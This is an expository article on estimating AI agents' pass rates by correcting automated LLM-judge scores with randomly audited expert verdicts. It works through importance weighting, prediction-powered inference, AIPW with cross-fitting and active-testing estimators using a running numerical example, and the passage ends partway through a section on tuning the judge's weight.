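# Selective auditing of model evaluations: combining automated judge scores with verified outcomes

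## What selective auditing is and why simple averages fail

Selective auditing is a method for measuring how well an AI system performs when properly checking every output would cost too much. An evaluator starts with a large set of outputs, such as several thousand transcripts of an AI agent handling customer requests. An automated judge, usually a second language model, scores all of them cheaply but with some error. The evaluator then randomly selects a few hundred, using known probabilities, for experts to check. The evaluator uses these checks to estimate the judge's average error and corrects the judge's overall figure by that amount.

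Audits are selective because human review is much more expensive than automated judging. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how a firm can pick the best version of a customer-service system, gives example prices of one cent for a call to a judge and twenty cents for a human review. At those prices, evaluating 10,000 transcripts costs $100 with a judge and $2,000 with human reviewers. The gap is far wider when the reviewer has to be a physician or a security engineer.

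Teams often collect both judge scores and human ratings but don't make full use of the human ratings, which are the better measurement. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes evaluators who use human ratings only to validate the judge and then discard them. Selective auditing uses those ratings in the estimate.

### The basic terms

The *verified outcome* is the costly measurement that defines what the evaluator wants to know, such as an expert's verdict on whether the agent completed the task. An *audit* means obtaining that outcome for one output. Y denotes the verified outcome and F the judge's score. Below, both are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, though either could be a grade in between. Because Y defines the target, the method can do no better than the experts, and any mistake they share remains in the corrected estimate.

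The *residual* is Y − F. It equals −1 when the judge passes a transcript that the expert fails (a false pass), +1 when the judge fails a transcript that the expert passes (a false fail), and 0 when they agree.

The *audit rule* gives each output an *audit probability*, π, which is the chance that the evaluator audits it. The rule may use anything available before the audit, including the judge's score and confidence, but not the verified outcome. The evaluator must record π for every output and keep it above zero. Ao and colleagues explain that if the evaluator never audits some region of the outputs, the data put no limit on how wrong the judge might be there.

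An estimate depends on which audits are randomly drawn, so repeating the draw many times would produce a range of estimates. The *bias* is the average of those estimates minus the truth. The *variance* is their average squared distance from their own average, and the *standard error* is its square root, which is in the same units as the estimate. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the truth, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. More audits shrink the variance, but whether they also reduce the bias depends on how the evaluator combines them.

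### A running example

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 agent transcripts, the judge labels each one pass or fail and marks the label as confident or not confident. These confidence marks split the pool into two *strata*, which are groups formed from information available before any audit.

| | Judge confident | Judge unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge passes | 6,400 | 1,200 | 7,600 |
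| False passes | 280 | 520 | 800 |
| False fails | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| True passes | 6,160 | 880 | 7,040 |
| Judge's pass rate | 80.0% | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| True pass rate | 77.0% | 44.0% | 70.4% |

The evaluator can perform 500 audits. A real evaluator would see only the first two rows of counts and the judge's pass rates, and would use the audits to estimate the rest.

The judge agrees with the experts on 89.6% of transcripts and is wrong on the other 1,040. Many teams would accept that agreement rate as validation, but the judge's pass rate is still 5.6 points too high because it makes 560 more false passes than false fails (800 − 240). If the same 1,040 errors were split evenly between the two kinds, the average would be exactly right.

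The traditional alternative is a *fixed-fraction audit*, which ignores the judge, audits 500 transcripts chosen at random with equal probability, and reports the share that pass. That estimate has no bias and a standard error of 2.0 points, so its mean squared error is about 4 squared points. The judge's average has no variance for this pool, since the judge scores every transcript, but its squared bias is 31 squared points. About 66 random expert audits would therefore be as accurate as the uncorrected average of all 10,000 judge scores. The judge is still worth paying for, because a corrected judge average can have a smaller standard error than the 500 verdicts alone.

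### Which average is the target

The 70.4% is the true rate in this pool, but an evaluator may care about the population of tasks from which the pool came, including next month's requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the performance across the wider population of similar questions. The choice of measure can change a conclusion, because some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work.

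Random audits can be used to estimate both the pool average and the population average. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that an estimate of the kind selective auditing uses is exactly unbiased for the pool average, and also for the population average if the pool's episodes are independent draws from the population. The estimate is less certain for the population, however. Verifying all 10,000 transcripts removes all error from the pool average, but that average still has a standard error of about 0.46 points as an estimate of the population average.

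With 500 audits out of 10,000, the distinction between pool and population makes little difference. The plain random sample has a standard error of 1.99 points for the pool and 2.04 for the population. The distinction matters much more when the sample includes a large share of the pool. If the evaluator verifies half of a 500-task benchmark, the standard error for the pool is only 71% of the one for the population. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) checked advance predictions of precision against real benchmark results and found that they were off by 13–35% when they didn't adjust for the share of the pool sampled.

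Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, argue for using the pool as the target because this requires no assumption about a wider distribution, which keeps shifting as a deployed system and its users change. However, the result then covers only the transcripts in the pool. In the running example, the target is the pool unless stated otherwise.

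### Judge scores alone

The simplest estimate treats the judge's scores as if they were verified outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) calls this the imputation approach. It carries the judge's bias into the result. Scoring more transcripts narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias, so the estimate looks more reliable than it is. An evaluator who treated the 76.0% as an ordinary sample average would compute a 95% interval for the population from about 75.2% to 76.8%. With a million similar transcripts, the interval would be ten times narrower and still centre on 76.0%.

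Judge scores rank two agents correctly if the judge overrates both by the same amount, but they can't guarantee a correct ranking in general. Ao and colleagues prove this in the first part of their Theorem 1, which covers any procedure that never audits, however many outputs it scores and however it decides to stop. For every such procedure, there are two possible situations that produce identical scores but have different best systems. In at least one of them, the procedure picks the wrong system with probability at least one half, so it can't guarantee better accuracy than a coin flip.

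The proof swaps the true outcomes of two agents with identical scores. Suppose agent A has the transcripts in the table, and agent B's transcripts receive exactly the same scores but with the judge's error counts reversed, giving 240 false passes and 800 false fails. B's true pass rate is then 81.6%, against 70.4% for A. If the agents' true outcomes are exchanged and the scores stay the same, a procedure that uses only scores must behave as it did before. If it picks A with probability p, it errs with probability p before the exchange and 1 − p after it, and one of those is at least a half. Ao and colleagues' version uses two systems whose scores are both fair coin flips and whose true averages are 0.6 and 0.4.

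The theorem is a worst-case result. It allows the judge's bias to take any form and to differ between systems. An evaluator who somehow knew that the judge was equally generous to both agents could rank them without a single audit. But that knowledge would itself have to come from verified outcomes, and the available evidence gives little comfort. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent transcripts with expert labels. Three judges recognised 84–88% of the true successes among the shortest third of the transcripts, and 18–48% among the longest. An agent that succeeds slowly would look far worse to such judges than one that succeeds fast. (Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and it does not establish that length itself causes the drop.)

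The same finding undermines a fix that takes less work, which is to measure the judge's error rates once, on one set of transcripts, and apply the correction to every later agent. In the earlier analysis, correcting each AgentRewardBench agent's success rate using error rates measured on the other agents left errors ranging from −18.6 to +9.7 points.

### Averaging the audited cases

So the evaluator has to audit, and it makes sense to audit at the highest rate where the judge is least reliable. In the example, the judge errs on 36% of the unsure transcripts and 4% of the confident ones. Suppose the evaluator audits 289 confident transcripts and 211 unsure ones. The audit probability is then 3.6% for a confident transcript and about 10.6% for an unsure one.

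What goes wrong is the next step, if the evaluator simply averages the 500 verdicts. On average 77% of the first group and 44% of the second will pass, which gives

(289 × 0.77 + 211 × 0.44) / 500 = 63.1%.

The true rate is 70.4%. Unsure transcripts make up 20% of the pool but 42% of the audits, and the agent does badly on them, so the simple average of the 500 expert verdicts is 7.3 points too low. That error is larger than the error from using the judge's scores alone.

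A bigger budget does not help. With 2,000 audits in the same proportions the average is still 63.1%, and only the standard error changes, from 2.0 points to 0.9. The second part of Ao and colleagues' Theorem 1 puts this in general form. There are situations, and audit rules that depend only on the judge's score, in which the unweighted mean of the audited outcomes converges to

E[πY] / E[π],

where E stands for the average over all outputs, and this limit differs from the true mean E[Y]. The reason is visible in the formula. Each output enters the audited sample in proportion to π, so the mean weights it by π whether or not the evaluator meant it to. Raising every audit probability by the same factor multiplies the top and the bottom alike and leaves the ratio where it was.

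The error in the plain average equals the covariance between the audit probability π and the outcome Y, divided by the average π. The error is zero if π is the same for every transcript or is uncorrelated with Y. But evaluators choose to audit doubtful cases because they differ from the rest, and agents tend to fail on transcripts the judge scores with low confidence, so π and Y tend to be correlated.

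In the proof, Ao and colleagues assume the judge's scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and they audit every output that scores above 0.5 but only a small fraction of the rest. The audited mean is too high by up to 0.25 if the true outcome equals the score, and too low by up to 0.25 if the outcome is one minus the score. They then construct two systems that the audited means rank in the wrong order. When low-scoring outputs are audited with probability 0.1, the audited means approach about 0.70 and 0.32, while the true means are 0.50 and 0.625.

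The same problem occurs in real data under much milder selection. Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they received from language models, so the true averages are known. They made responses that the user had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then estimated satisfaction as if all responses had been equally likely. With 5% of the responses sampled, the correlation between being in the sample and the rating was only 0.029. Even so, the bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals covered the truth far less often than 95% of the time. Kawano and colleagues cite the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's warning that more data can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

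The 500 verdicts themselves are sound. Weighting each stratum's audited average by its share of the pool gives 70.4% again (0.8 × 77.0 + 0.2 × 44.0). The evaluator also needs these weights when using the audits to correct the judge. Adding the unweighted average of the 500 residuals to the judge's 76.0% yields 67.5%, which is closer than either simple average but still 2.9 points too low.

The weights depend on the random audit rule. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out what the audited verdicts establish without any information about how the evaluator picked those cases. In the running example, about 315 of the 500 audited transcripts pass, and the other 9,500 could all pass or all fail, so the true rate is between 3% and 98%. Any narrower range relies on the audit rule, so the evaluator must fix the rule beforehand and record its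 probabilities. If a reviewer picks interesting cases by instinct, there are no known probabilities from which to calculate weights.

### Where the method comes from

Statisticians had this argument ninety years ago about people and households. In the 1920s, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to keep a sample of Italy's 1921 census before the original sheets were destroyed. They rejected random sampling and deliberately chose 29 of the country's 214 districts that together would resemble Italy. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, compared this purposive selection with random sampling and examined the assumptions that purposive selection needs. He asked for estimates whose average over repeated samples equals the target, and he proposed the confidence interval to express their uncertainty. A later history, *Sample survey theory and methods*, credits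 him with laying the foundations of probability sampling.

Purposive selection is still in use. Kawano and colleagues observe that evaluators often score a model on a curated subset of a benchmark and predict the full result from it. They cite a study in which no such method consistently beat the average score on a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the models used to make the predictions.

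Neyman's successors let the selection probabilities vary. According to *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities*, Hansen and Hurwitz first suggested this in 1943, for samples in which a unit can be drawn more than once. Narain in 1951 and Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, developed the theory for samples without repeats. Their method divides each sampled value by its probability of selection, so an output with a 5% chance of being audited counts twenty times. In 1994 James Robins and colleagues, working on missing data in regression, combined such weights with a prediction of the missing value. Statisticians call the resulting methods augmented inverse-probability weighting, and a judge's score can serve as the prediction.

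Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the idea to language systems before language models were good enough to act as judges. Their automatic scores were measures such as ROUGE, which counts the overlap of words between a system's answer and a reference answer. They averaged the differences between human judgments and automatic scores, rather than the human judgments themselves. The estimate was essentially unbiased, but it cut the cost of evaluation by only 7–13%. They also proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance, so a better formula would not have produced a large saving. The metric correlated weakly with human judgment (0.31 on one question-answering system), and noise in the human judgments reduced the saving further.

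Five years later Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the approach its current name, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), and extended it from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, for predictions from any machine-learning system. They acknowledge that for a plain average their formula is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling. The basic version of PPI assumes that the verified cases are an ordinary random sample. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) removed that restriction. Its method is more likely to collect a verified outcome where the model is uncertain than where it is confident, and it divides each residual by the probability that the case was chosen for verification. PPI is the special case in which all these probabilities are equal. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method needed at least 80% fewer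 labels than a classical estimate in the best cases.

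## Correcting the judge's average with audited outcomes

Weighting the 500 verdicts by stratum gives an unbiased pass rate but doesn't use the judge's scores for the other 9,500 transcripts. The estimator in Zrnic and Candès keeps all 10,000 scores and uses the audits only to measure the judge's error.

### Building the estimator

For any transcript, the verified outcome equals the judge's score plus the residual: Y = F + (Y − F). Averaging both sides over the pool gives

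mean of Y = mean of F + mean of (Y − F).

In the running example, 70.4% = 76.0% − 5.6 points. The evaluator knows the judge's average, 76.0%, because the judge scored every transcript. The audits are needed only to estimate the mean residual.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the same identity to survey research, where a model predicts answers for a large file of people and a smaller survey collects real answers. The file and the survey can be separate samples, so the correction depends on both representing the same population. An evaluator who draws the audits from the scored pool doesn't need this assumption.

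In the example, a plain average of the audited residuals gave an estimate of 67.5% because the evaluator audited transcripts at a higher rate when the judge was unsure about them. To correct for this, the evaluator multiplies each audited residual by its *importance weight*, which is one divided by the probability of auditing that transcript. Horvitz and Thompson weighted sampled values in the same way.

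Number the outputs in the pool from 1 to N. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Fᵢ + (Aᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Fᵢ) ].

Here θ̂ is the estimated mean, and the sum runs over all N outputs. Fᵢ is the judge's score for output i, Yᵢ is its verified outcome, and πᵢ is its audit probability. Aᵢ is 1 if the evaluator audits output i and 0 if not. When Aᵢ is 0, the residual term is zero, so the formula uses only verified outcomes from audited outputs.

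Each of the 289 audits of transcripts the judge was confident about has an importance weight of 8,000/289 = 27.7, and each of the 211 audits of transcripts it was unsure about has a weight of 2,000/211 = 9.5. On average, the residuals sum to −8.67 in the first group and −33.76 in the second. Multiplying these sums by the weights gives −240 and −320, the judge's true net errors in the two strata. Dividing their total, −560, by the 10,000 transcripts gives a correction of −5.6 percentage points, so the estimate averages 70.4%.

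### Why the estimate is unbiased

Hold the pool fixed, so that every F and every Y is a fixed number and only the audit draw is random. The average value of Aᵢ is πᵢ, because Aᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise. The average contribution of output i is therefore

Fᵢ + (πᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Fᵢ) = Fᵢ + Yᵢ − Fᵢ = Yᵢ.

Adding the contributions and dividing by N gives the mean of Y, which completes the proof. The table shows this calculation for a pool of four transcripts with different audit probabilities.

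| Transcript | F | Y | π | Contribution if not audited | Contribution if audited | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct pass | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 + 0/0.1 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, false pass | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 − 1/0.1 = −9 | 0 | 9 |
| 3, false pass | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 1/0.5 = −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, false fail | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 + 1/0.5 = 2 | 1 | 1 |

For transcript 2, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is its true outcome. The averages match Y in every row. Only the average over the pool is meaningful, because the individual contributions, such as −9, are not sensible grades for their transcripts.

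The proof requires only that the evaluator decide at random whether to perform each audit, with a known probability above zero, and that this probability not depend on the unseen outcome, given everything recorded before the audit. Ao and colleagues state these conditions as formal assumptions, and each has a visible consequence when it fails.

Suppose the log records a 5% audit probability for every transcript, but customers complain about the tasks the agent failed, and each complaint doubles the chance of an audit. The evaluator doesn't record the complaints, so failed transcripts are audited at a 10% rate but weighted as if the rate were 5%. The 800 false passes therefore count as 1,600 on average, and the estimate averages 76.0 − 13.6 = 62.4%, regardless of the pool's size.

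A selection probability of zero biases the estimate. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that when a selection rule ignores some cases entirely, the weighted estimate loses exactly their share of the total. With residual correction, the estimate loses only the residuals of the ignored outputs, which keep their judge scores. An evaluator who never audits the confident transcripts omits their residuals, which sum to −240, and reports 72.8% on average. Without a judge, the same rule would omit all 6,160 passing transcripts in that stratum, and the evaluator would report 8.8%.

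The proof holds whatever the quality of F. The judge could flip coins, favour long answers or be wrong almost every time, and the estimate would still average 70.4%. A judge that reverses every label from the judge in the example passes 24.0% of the transcripts and agrees with the experts on only 10.4% of them. Its mean residual is +46.4 points, and 24.0 + 46.4 = 70.4. The proof does require each output's score to be fixed without knowledge of that output's verdict, which matters once the evaluator starts training a model on the audits.

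### What determines the variance

A bad judge costs precision. For a fixed pool, the error of the estimate is

θ̂ − mean of Y = (1/N) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ)(Aᵢ/πᵢ − 1).

The variance of Aᵢ is πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), as for any coin with probability πᵢ. Dividing Aᵢ by πᵢ divides its variance by πᵢ², which leaves (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ, or 1/πᵢ − 1. If the evaluator flips a separate coin for each output, the variances add up, and the variance of the estimate for the pool is

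(1/N²) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ)²(1/πᵢ − 1).

Taking the population as the target adds Var(Y)/N, where Var(Y) is the variance of the outcomes. The total is the formula in Zrnic and Candès:

Var(θ̂) = (1/N) { Var(Y) + E[(Y − F)²(1/π − 1)] }.

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if experts verified everything, and neither the judge nor the audit rule can reduce it. In the example, it corresponds to the 0.46 points that remain after 10,000 audits.

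The second term is the variance added by auditing only some outputs. An output with no residual adds nothing, however low its audit probability. An output with a large residual adds little if its audit probability is high and a lot if it is low. The last column of the small table gives this amount for each transcript. Transcripts 2 and 3 are both false passes, but transcript 2 contributes nine times as much because its audit probability is 10% rather than 50%. At 1%, it would contribute 99. Evaluators tend to give transcripts small audit probabilities when the judge is confident, so the judge's high-confidence errors add the most variance. The best choice of audit probabilities also follows from this term.

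### The example with 500 random audits

Suppose the evaluator draws exactly 500 of the 10,000 transcripts, each with the same chance of selection. Every audit probability is 500/10,000 = 5%, every importance weight is 20, and the estimate simplifies to the judge's average plus the average of the 500 residuals. On average, the experts find 40 false passes and 12 false fails, so the expected correction is (12 − 40)/500 = −5.6 points.

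This is the prediction-powered mean of Angelopoulos and colleagues. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) traces the formula to a 1976 paper by Cassel and colleagues on surveys. Mozer also argues that PPI's main guarantee, that it remains valid however poor the predictions are, is the defining property of what survey statisticians call model-assisted estimation.

The connection is useful in practice because the survey literature already has the variance for a fixed number of random audits. If n is the number of audits and S² is the variance of whatever the evaluator averages over the pool, the variance of the estimate is

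(1 − n/N) × S²/n.

With verdicts alone, S² is the variance of Y, which is 0.704 × 0.296 = 0.2084. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.2084/500) = 0.0199, or 1.99 points.

With residual correction, S² is the variance of the residuals. 10.4% of them are +1 or −1 and the rest are zero, so their average square is 0.104. Subtracting the square of their mean, 0.056² = 0.0031, leaves 0.1009. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.1009/500) = 0.0138, or 1.38 points.

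Precision improves because about 448 of the 500 audited residuals are exactly zero, while the verdicts are a mixture of about 352 passes and 148 fails. An evaluator who ignored the judge would need about 980 expert verdicts to reach the same precision. At the example prices of $0.20 per expert verdict and $0.01 per judge score, the extra 480 verdicts would cost $96 and the 10,000 scores cost $100, so using the judge costs slightly more than it saves. If an expert verdict costs $2 instead, using the judge saves about $860 overall.

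PPI papers often treat the audited cases and the scored cases as two separate samples. The judge's average is then also an estimate, which adds Var(F)/N to the variance. In the example, this would raise the standard error from 1.38 to 1.48 points. Mozer calls such differences negligible when there are hundreds of audits and at least thousands of scored cases.

Residual correction can also make the estimate less precise. With the judge that always gives the opposite label, the residuals have a variance of 0.68 and the standard error is 3.60 points, almost twice that from the verdicts alone. The correction helps only if the residuals vary less than the outcomes, which requires the covariance between Y and F to exceed half the variance of F. For the original judge, the covariance is 0.145 and half the variance of F is 0.091. If a judge doesn't meet this condition, the evaluator can reduce the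 weight on its scores, to zero if necessary.

A judge that passes every transcript neither improves nor reduces precision. Its residual is always Y − 1, which varies exactly as much as Y, so with a fixed number of audits the standard error stays at 1.99 points. Only errors that differ from one output to the next reduce precision, because the correction removes a constant error by subtracting the same amount every time.

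### Coin flips or a fixed number of audits

That last point assumes a fixed number of audits. If the evaluator instead audits each of the 10,000 transcripts independently with 5% probability, the number of audits averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 22, but the formula still multiplies every residual by 20. A draw with 530 audits therefore gives a correction that is 6% too large on average, −5.9 points instead of −5.6. The variation in the number of audits raises the standard error from 1.38 to 1.41 points.

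The effect is much larger for an estimate built from weighted verdicts alone. Drawing 530 audits instead of the planned 500 then inflates the whole pass rate by 6%, to 74.6%. The standard error is 3.66 points, compared with 1.99 when the number of audits is fixed. Dividing by the actual number of audits instead of the planned number corrects most of this when all the audit probabilities are equal.

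Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, work out the difference for any set of audit probabilities. In large pools, coin flips add

(1/N) × (mean of (Y − F)(1 − π))² / (mean of π(1 − π))

to the variance. The numerator is close to the squared average residual when the audit probabilities are small, so the penalty is largest for a judge with a strong overall bias. It can never be negative, which means that a fixed number is never worse in the limit. Skalnes and Oberst give a pool in which every value is the same as an extreme case. Any fixed-size random sample with equal probabilities recovers the average exactly, but the coin-flip estimate still moves with the number of heads.

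Their experiments averaged results over 5,000 repeated draws at each of five budgets between 100 and 1,000 labels. On simulated data with a predictor that was always 1 too high, fixing the number of labels cut the typical error by 30%. With an unbiased predictor, it made no significant difference. On a survey about approval of Joe Biden, with a predictor deliberately shifted to overstate approval by 35%, the reduction was 16%. With the original predictors from Zrnic and Candès, the two designs gave errors within 2% of each other. An evaluator whose judge is off by a few points should expect a small gain like the one in the running example, and the budget is usually a stronger reason to fix the number of labels.

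Fixing the number of audited outputs in advance is easy when every output has the same probability of selection, and nearly as easy with strata, where the evaluator draws a set number from each. It is harder when each output has its own probability. One method flips a weighted coin for every output and repeats the full set of flips until exactly n coins come up heads. Discarding the other sets changes each output's chance of selection, so the coins need slightly different probabilities from the intended ones, which an algorithm from 1994 computes. In the Python package that Skalnes and Oberst released, the set-up took between 0.4 and 17 seconds for 1,000 labels and pools of up to 190,000 outputs.

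The unbiasedness proof covers both designs because it uses only each output's own audit probability, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the audits are independent. The variance formula with (Y − F)²(1/π − 1), however, assumes that each output is selected for audit independently.

### Replacing the raw score with a fitted model

The proof still holds if F is replaced by any prediction that doesn't depend on the output's own verdict or audit draw. The judge's raw label is rarely the best prediction available. In the running example, 95.6% of the judge's confident passes are true passes, compared with 56.7% of its unsure passes, 25.0% of its unsure fails and 2.5% of its confident fails. An evaluator who knew these four rates could use them as predictions, so an unsure pass would score 0.567 instead of 1.

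The *augmented inverse-probability-weighted* estimator (AIPW) does this with a fitted model:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ m(Vᵢ) + (Aᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − m(Vᵢ)) ].

Vᵢ stands for everything known about output i before the audit, such as the judge's score, its confidence and the length of the transcript. The function m predicts the outcome from Vᵢ. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) treats AIPW as a family of estimators, one for each choice of m. With random audits, setting m to zero gives the mean of the verdicts, and setting it to the judge's score gives the prediction-powered mean. A poor m reduces precision but adds no bias. The estimator is most precise when m is the true average outcome among outputs with the same V, so *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* recommends recalibrating a judge's scores before using them.

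Using the four rates above as predictions reduces the variance of the residuals from 0.1009 to 0.0751. This lowers the standard error for 500 random audits from 1.38 to 1.19 points. A real evaluator would do slightly worse because they have to estimate the rates.

The evaluator can easily go wrong when fitting m to the audits, which are the natural data to use. A very flexible model could memorise the verdict on every audited transcript and return the judge's score for all the others. Every audited residual would then be zero, and so would the correction. The estimate would be the average of 500 true outcomes and 9,500 judge scores, or 75.7%, which retains nearly all of the judge's bias. Less flexible models have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they fit the audited cases better than the rest, which makes the audited residuals too small to represent the unaudited ones.

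*Cross-fitting* prevents this by predicting each output with a model fitted without that output's verdict. The evaluator splits the pool at random into, say, ten parts. For each part, the evaluator fits the model on the audited cases in the other nine and uses it to predict every output in the part left out. The evaluator then puts these predictions into the formula as usual. With ten parts, each fit uses about 90% of the audits, and the correction still uses all of them.

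Ameur and colleagues prove that if the evaluator draws the audits independently with fixed probabilities, the cross-fitted estimate is exactly unbiased for the pool, even when the model is wrong. As before, the prediction for output i is fixed given the other parts of the pool, so it cancels when averaged over the audit draw. Drawing a fixed total from the whole pool introduces a slight bias, because the number of audits in nine parts determines the number in the tenth. Drawing a fixed number from each part removes this bias.

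Cross-fitting is less important for simple models because two or three coefficients fitted to 500 audits can't memorise much, unlike a fine-tuned language model. Survey statisticians have long fitted small regressions to the same sample they use for the correction, and Mozer notes that the estimate still converges to the right answer as the sample grows.

Evaluators who audit outputs as they arrive can also predict each output's verdict with a model fitted only to earlier audits. Ao and colleagues prove that every term in the sum then has the correct average, provided the prediction is fixed before the audit draw. Their example is a + λF, limited to the range from 0 to 1, with a and λ learned from past verdicts. Zrnic and Candès instead retrain the model each time a new batch of labels comes in. The early outputs then get poor predictions, which makes the estimate less precise but does not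 bias it.

Ameur and colleagues compared cross-fitted AIPW with the shortcut of measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every agent. They ran 250 simulations with four agents whose trajectories differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. The shortcut missed the true success rates by 16.8 points on average, even though it used the exact error rates for the calibration data. AIPW missed by 2.3 points when every case had the same chance of being audited, and by 2.1 points when cases with uncertain outcomes were audited more often. Its bias was below 0.3 points for every agent.

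A more refined shortcut, with separate error rates for 48 kinds of trajectory, was still off by 7.7 points after 4,800 calibration labels. AIPW was off by about 2 points when experts labelled a random 12% of the target episodes. AIPW had one advantage in this comparison, since it uses expert labels on each new agent and the shortcut uses none. The data were also partly synthetic, with no live judge. But the size of the gap fits the theory, because no number of labels from other agents can remove a bias specific to the agent being evaluated.

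### Choosing audits one at a time

Some evaluators want to choose each audit based on all previous verdicts and to stop at exactly n audits. An output's overall audit probability is then very hard to calculate, because it depends on every path the process could have taken. But the evaluator knows the probability at each step. Let q be the probability that the selection rule gave to the output chosen at step m, among those not yet audited.

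Farquhar and colleagues show that the obvious importance weight, 1/(Nq), gives a biased estimate. Each draw comes from the outputs not yet audited, so it carries information only about those, and the weighted average leaves out the ones already verified. In the running example with uniform picks and no judge, 500 audits weighted this way would give 68.6% on average. The error grows with more audits, and an evaluator who verified all 10,000 transcripts would report 35.2%, half the true rate.

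Farquhar and colleagues' first correction adds back the contribution of the outputs already audited. At step m, the evaluator divides the new verdict by Nq and adds the sum of all earlier verdicts divided by N. The first term estimates what the unaudited outputs contribute to the pool average, and the second is the known contribution of the audited ones. Each step therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the whole average, and the mean of these estimates over all n steps is the *plain unbiased risk estimator* (PURE). "Risk" is the machine-learning term for average loss, the quantity they were estimating.

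PURE has an odd feature. Early verdicts appear in every later step, so they count for more than late ones even if all the picks are uniform. With half of the pool audited, the first verdict has a weight of 1.5 and the last a weight of 0.5. The *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE) removes this imbalance by averaging the verdicts with the weights

v = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 ).

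When the m-th output is chosen, N − m + 1 outputs are still unaudited, so (N − m + 1)q is the ratio of the chosen output's selection probability to its probability under a uniform pick. If the two probabilities are equal, the weight is 1. If the output was half as likely to be chosen as under a uniform pick, the weight is close to 2 when the audits cover a small part of the pool. When the evaluator audits everything, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the true pool average. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE is unbiased and, under a mild condition on the selection rule, that its variance is never higher than PURE's.

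*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies LURE to language model evaluation and notes that uniform sampling is also unbiased. LURE therefore helps only if its selection rule lowers the variance. With a poor rule, the estimate is still unbiased but less precise than one from a uniform random sample.

LURE uses predictions only to choose which items to audit. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) also uses them in the estimate. For each audited item, the method takes the predicted loss minus the average predicted loss over the pool, multiplies it by λ, and subtracts the result from the verified loss. It then applies the LURE weights to these adjusted losses. The subtracted amounts average zero over the pool, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. Setting λ = 0 gives LURE.

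In the running example with λ = 1, a transcript has an adjusted value of 0.76 if the judge and the expert agree, whether it passed or failed. The value is −0.24 for a false pass and 1.76 for a false fail. Nearly nine in ten adjusted values are therefore identical, whereas the raw verdicts are a mixture of zeros and ones. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues report that their method gives more accurate estimates than existing active-testing methods on tabular regression and image classification. They did not test language-model judges, whose errors may be harder to predict than an image classifier's.

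## Choosing how much weight the judge's scores get

Residual correction gives the judge's scores full weight, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The estimate is also unbiased if every score is multiplied by one half or by zero, so the evaluator can look for the weight that gives the smallest standard error. The table compares the main options for the running example, with 500 audits spread evenly over the pool.

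| Use of the judge's scores | Standard error (points) | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| None: average the 500 verdicts | 1.99 | A judge that can't tell passes from fails |
| Full correction, weight 1 | 1.38 | Good scores and very few audits |
| Correction with the best single weight, 0.79 | 1.33 | A judge of unknown quality and at least a few dozen audits |
| Four strata from the judge's label and confidence, no correction | 1.19 | Audits that the evaluator has yet to draw |
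| Correction with calibrated scores | 1.19 | Graded scores, or audits already drawn without strata |
| Correction with the judge's two error rates | 1.79 | Verified cases with a different share of passes from the pool |

### Tuning the weight

Suppose the evaluator multiplies every score by a number λ before applying the correction. With a fixed-fraction audit, the estimate becomes

θ̂ = mean verdict in the audits + λ × (mean score in the pool − mean score in the audits).

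*PPI++* (2023) added a weight λ on the judge's scores to prediction-powered inference. Setting λ = 1 gives full residual correction, and λ = 0 gives the plain average of the verdicts. Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased.

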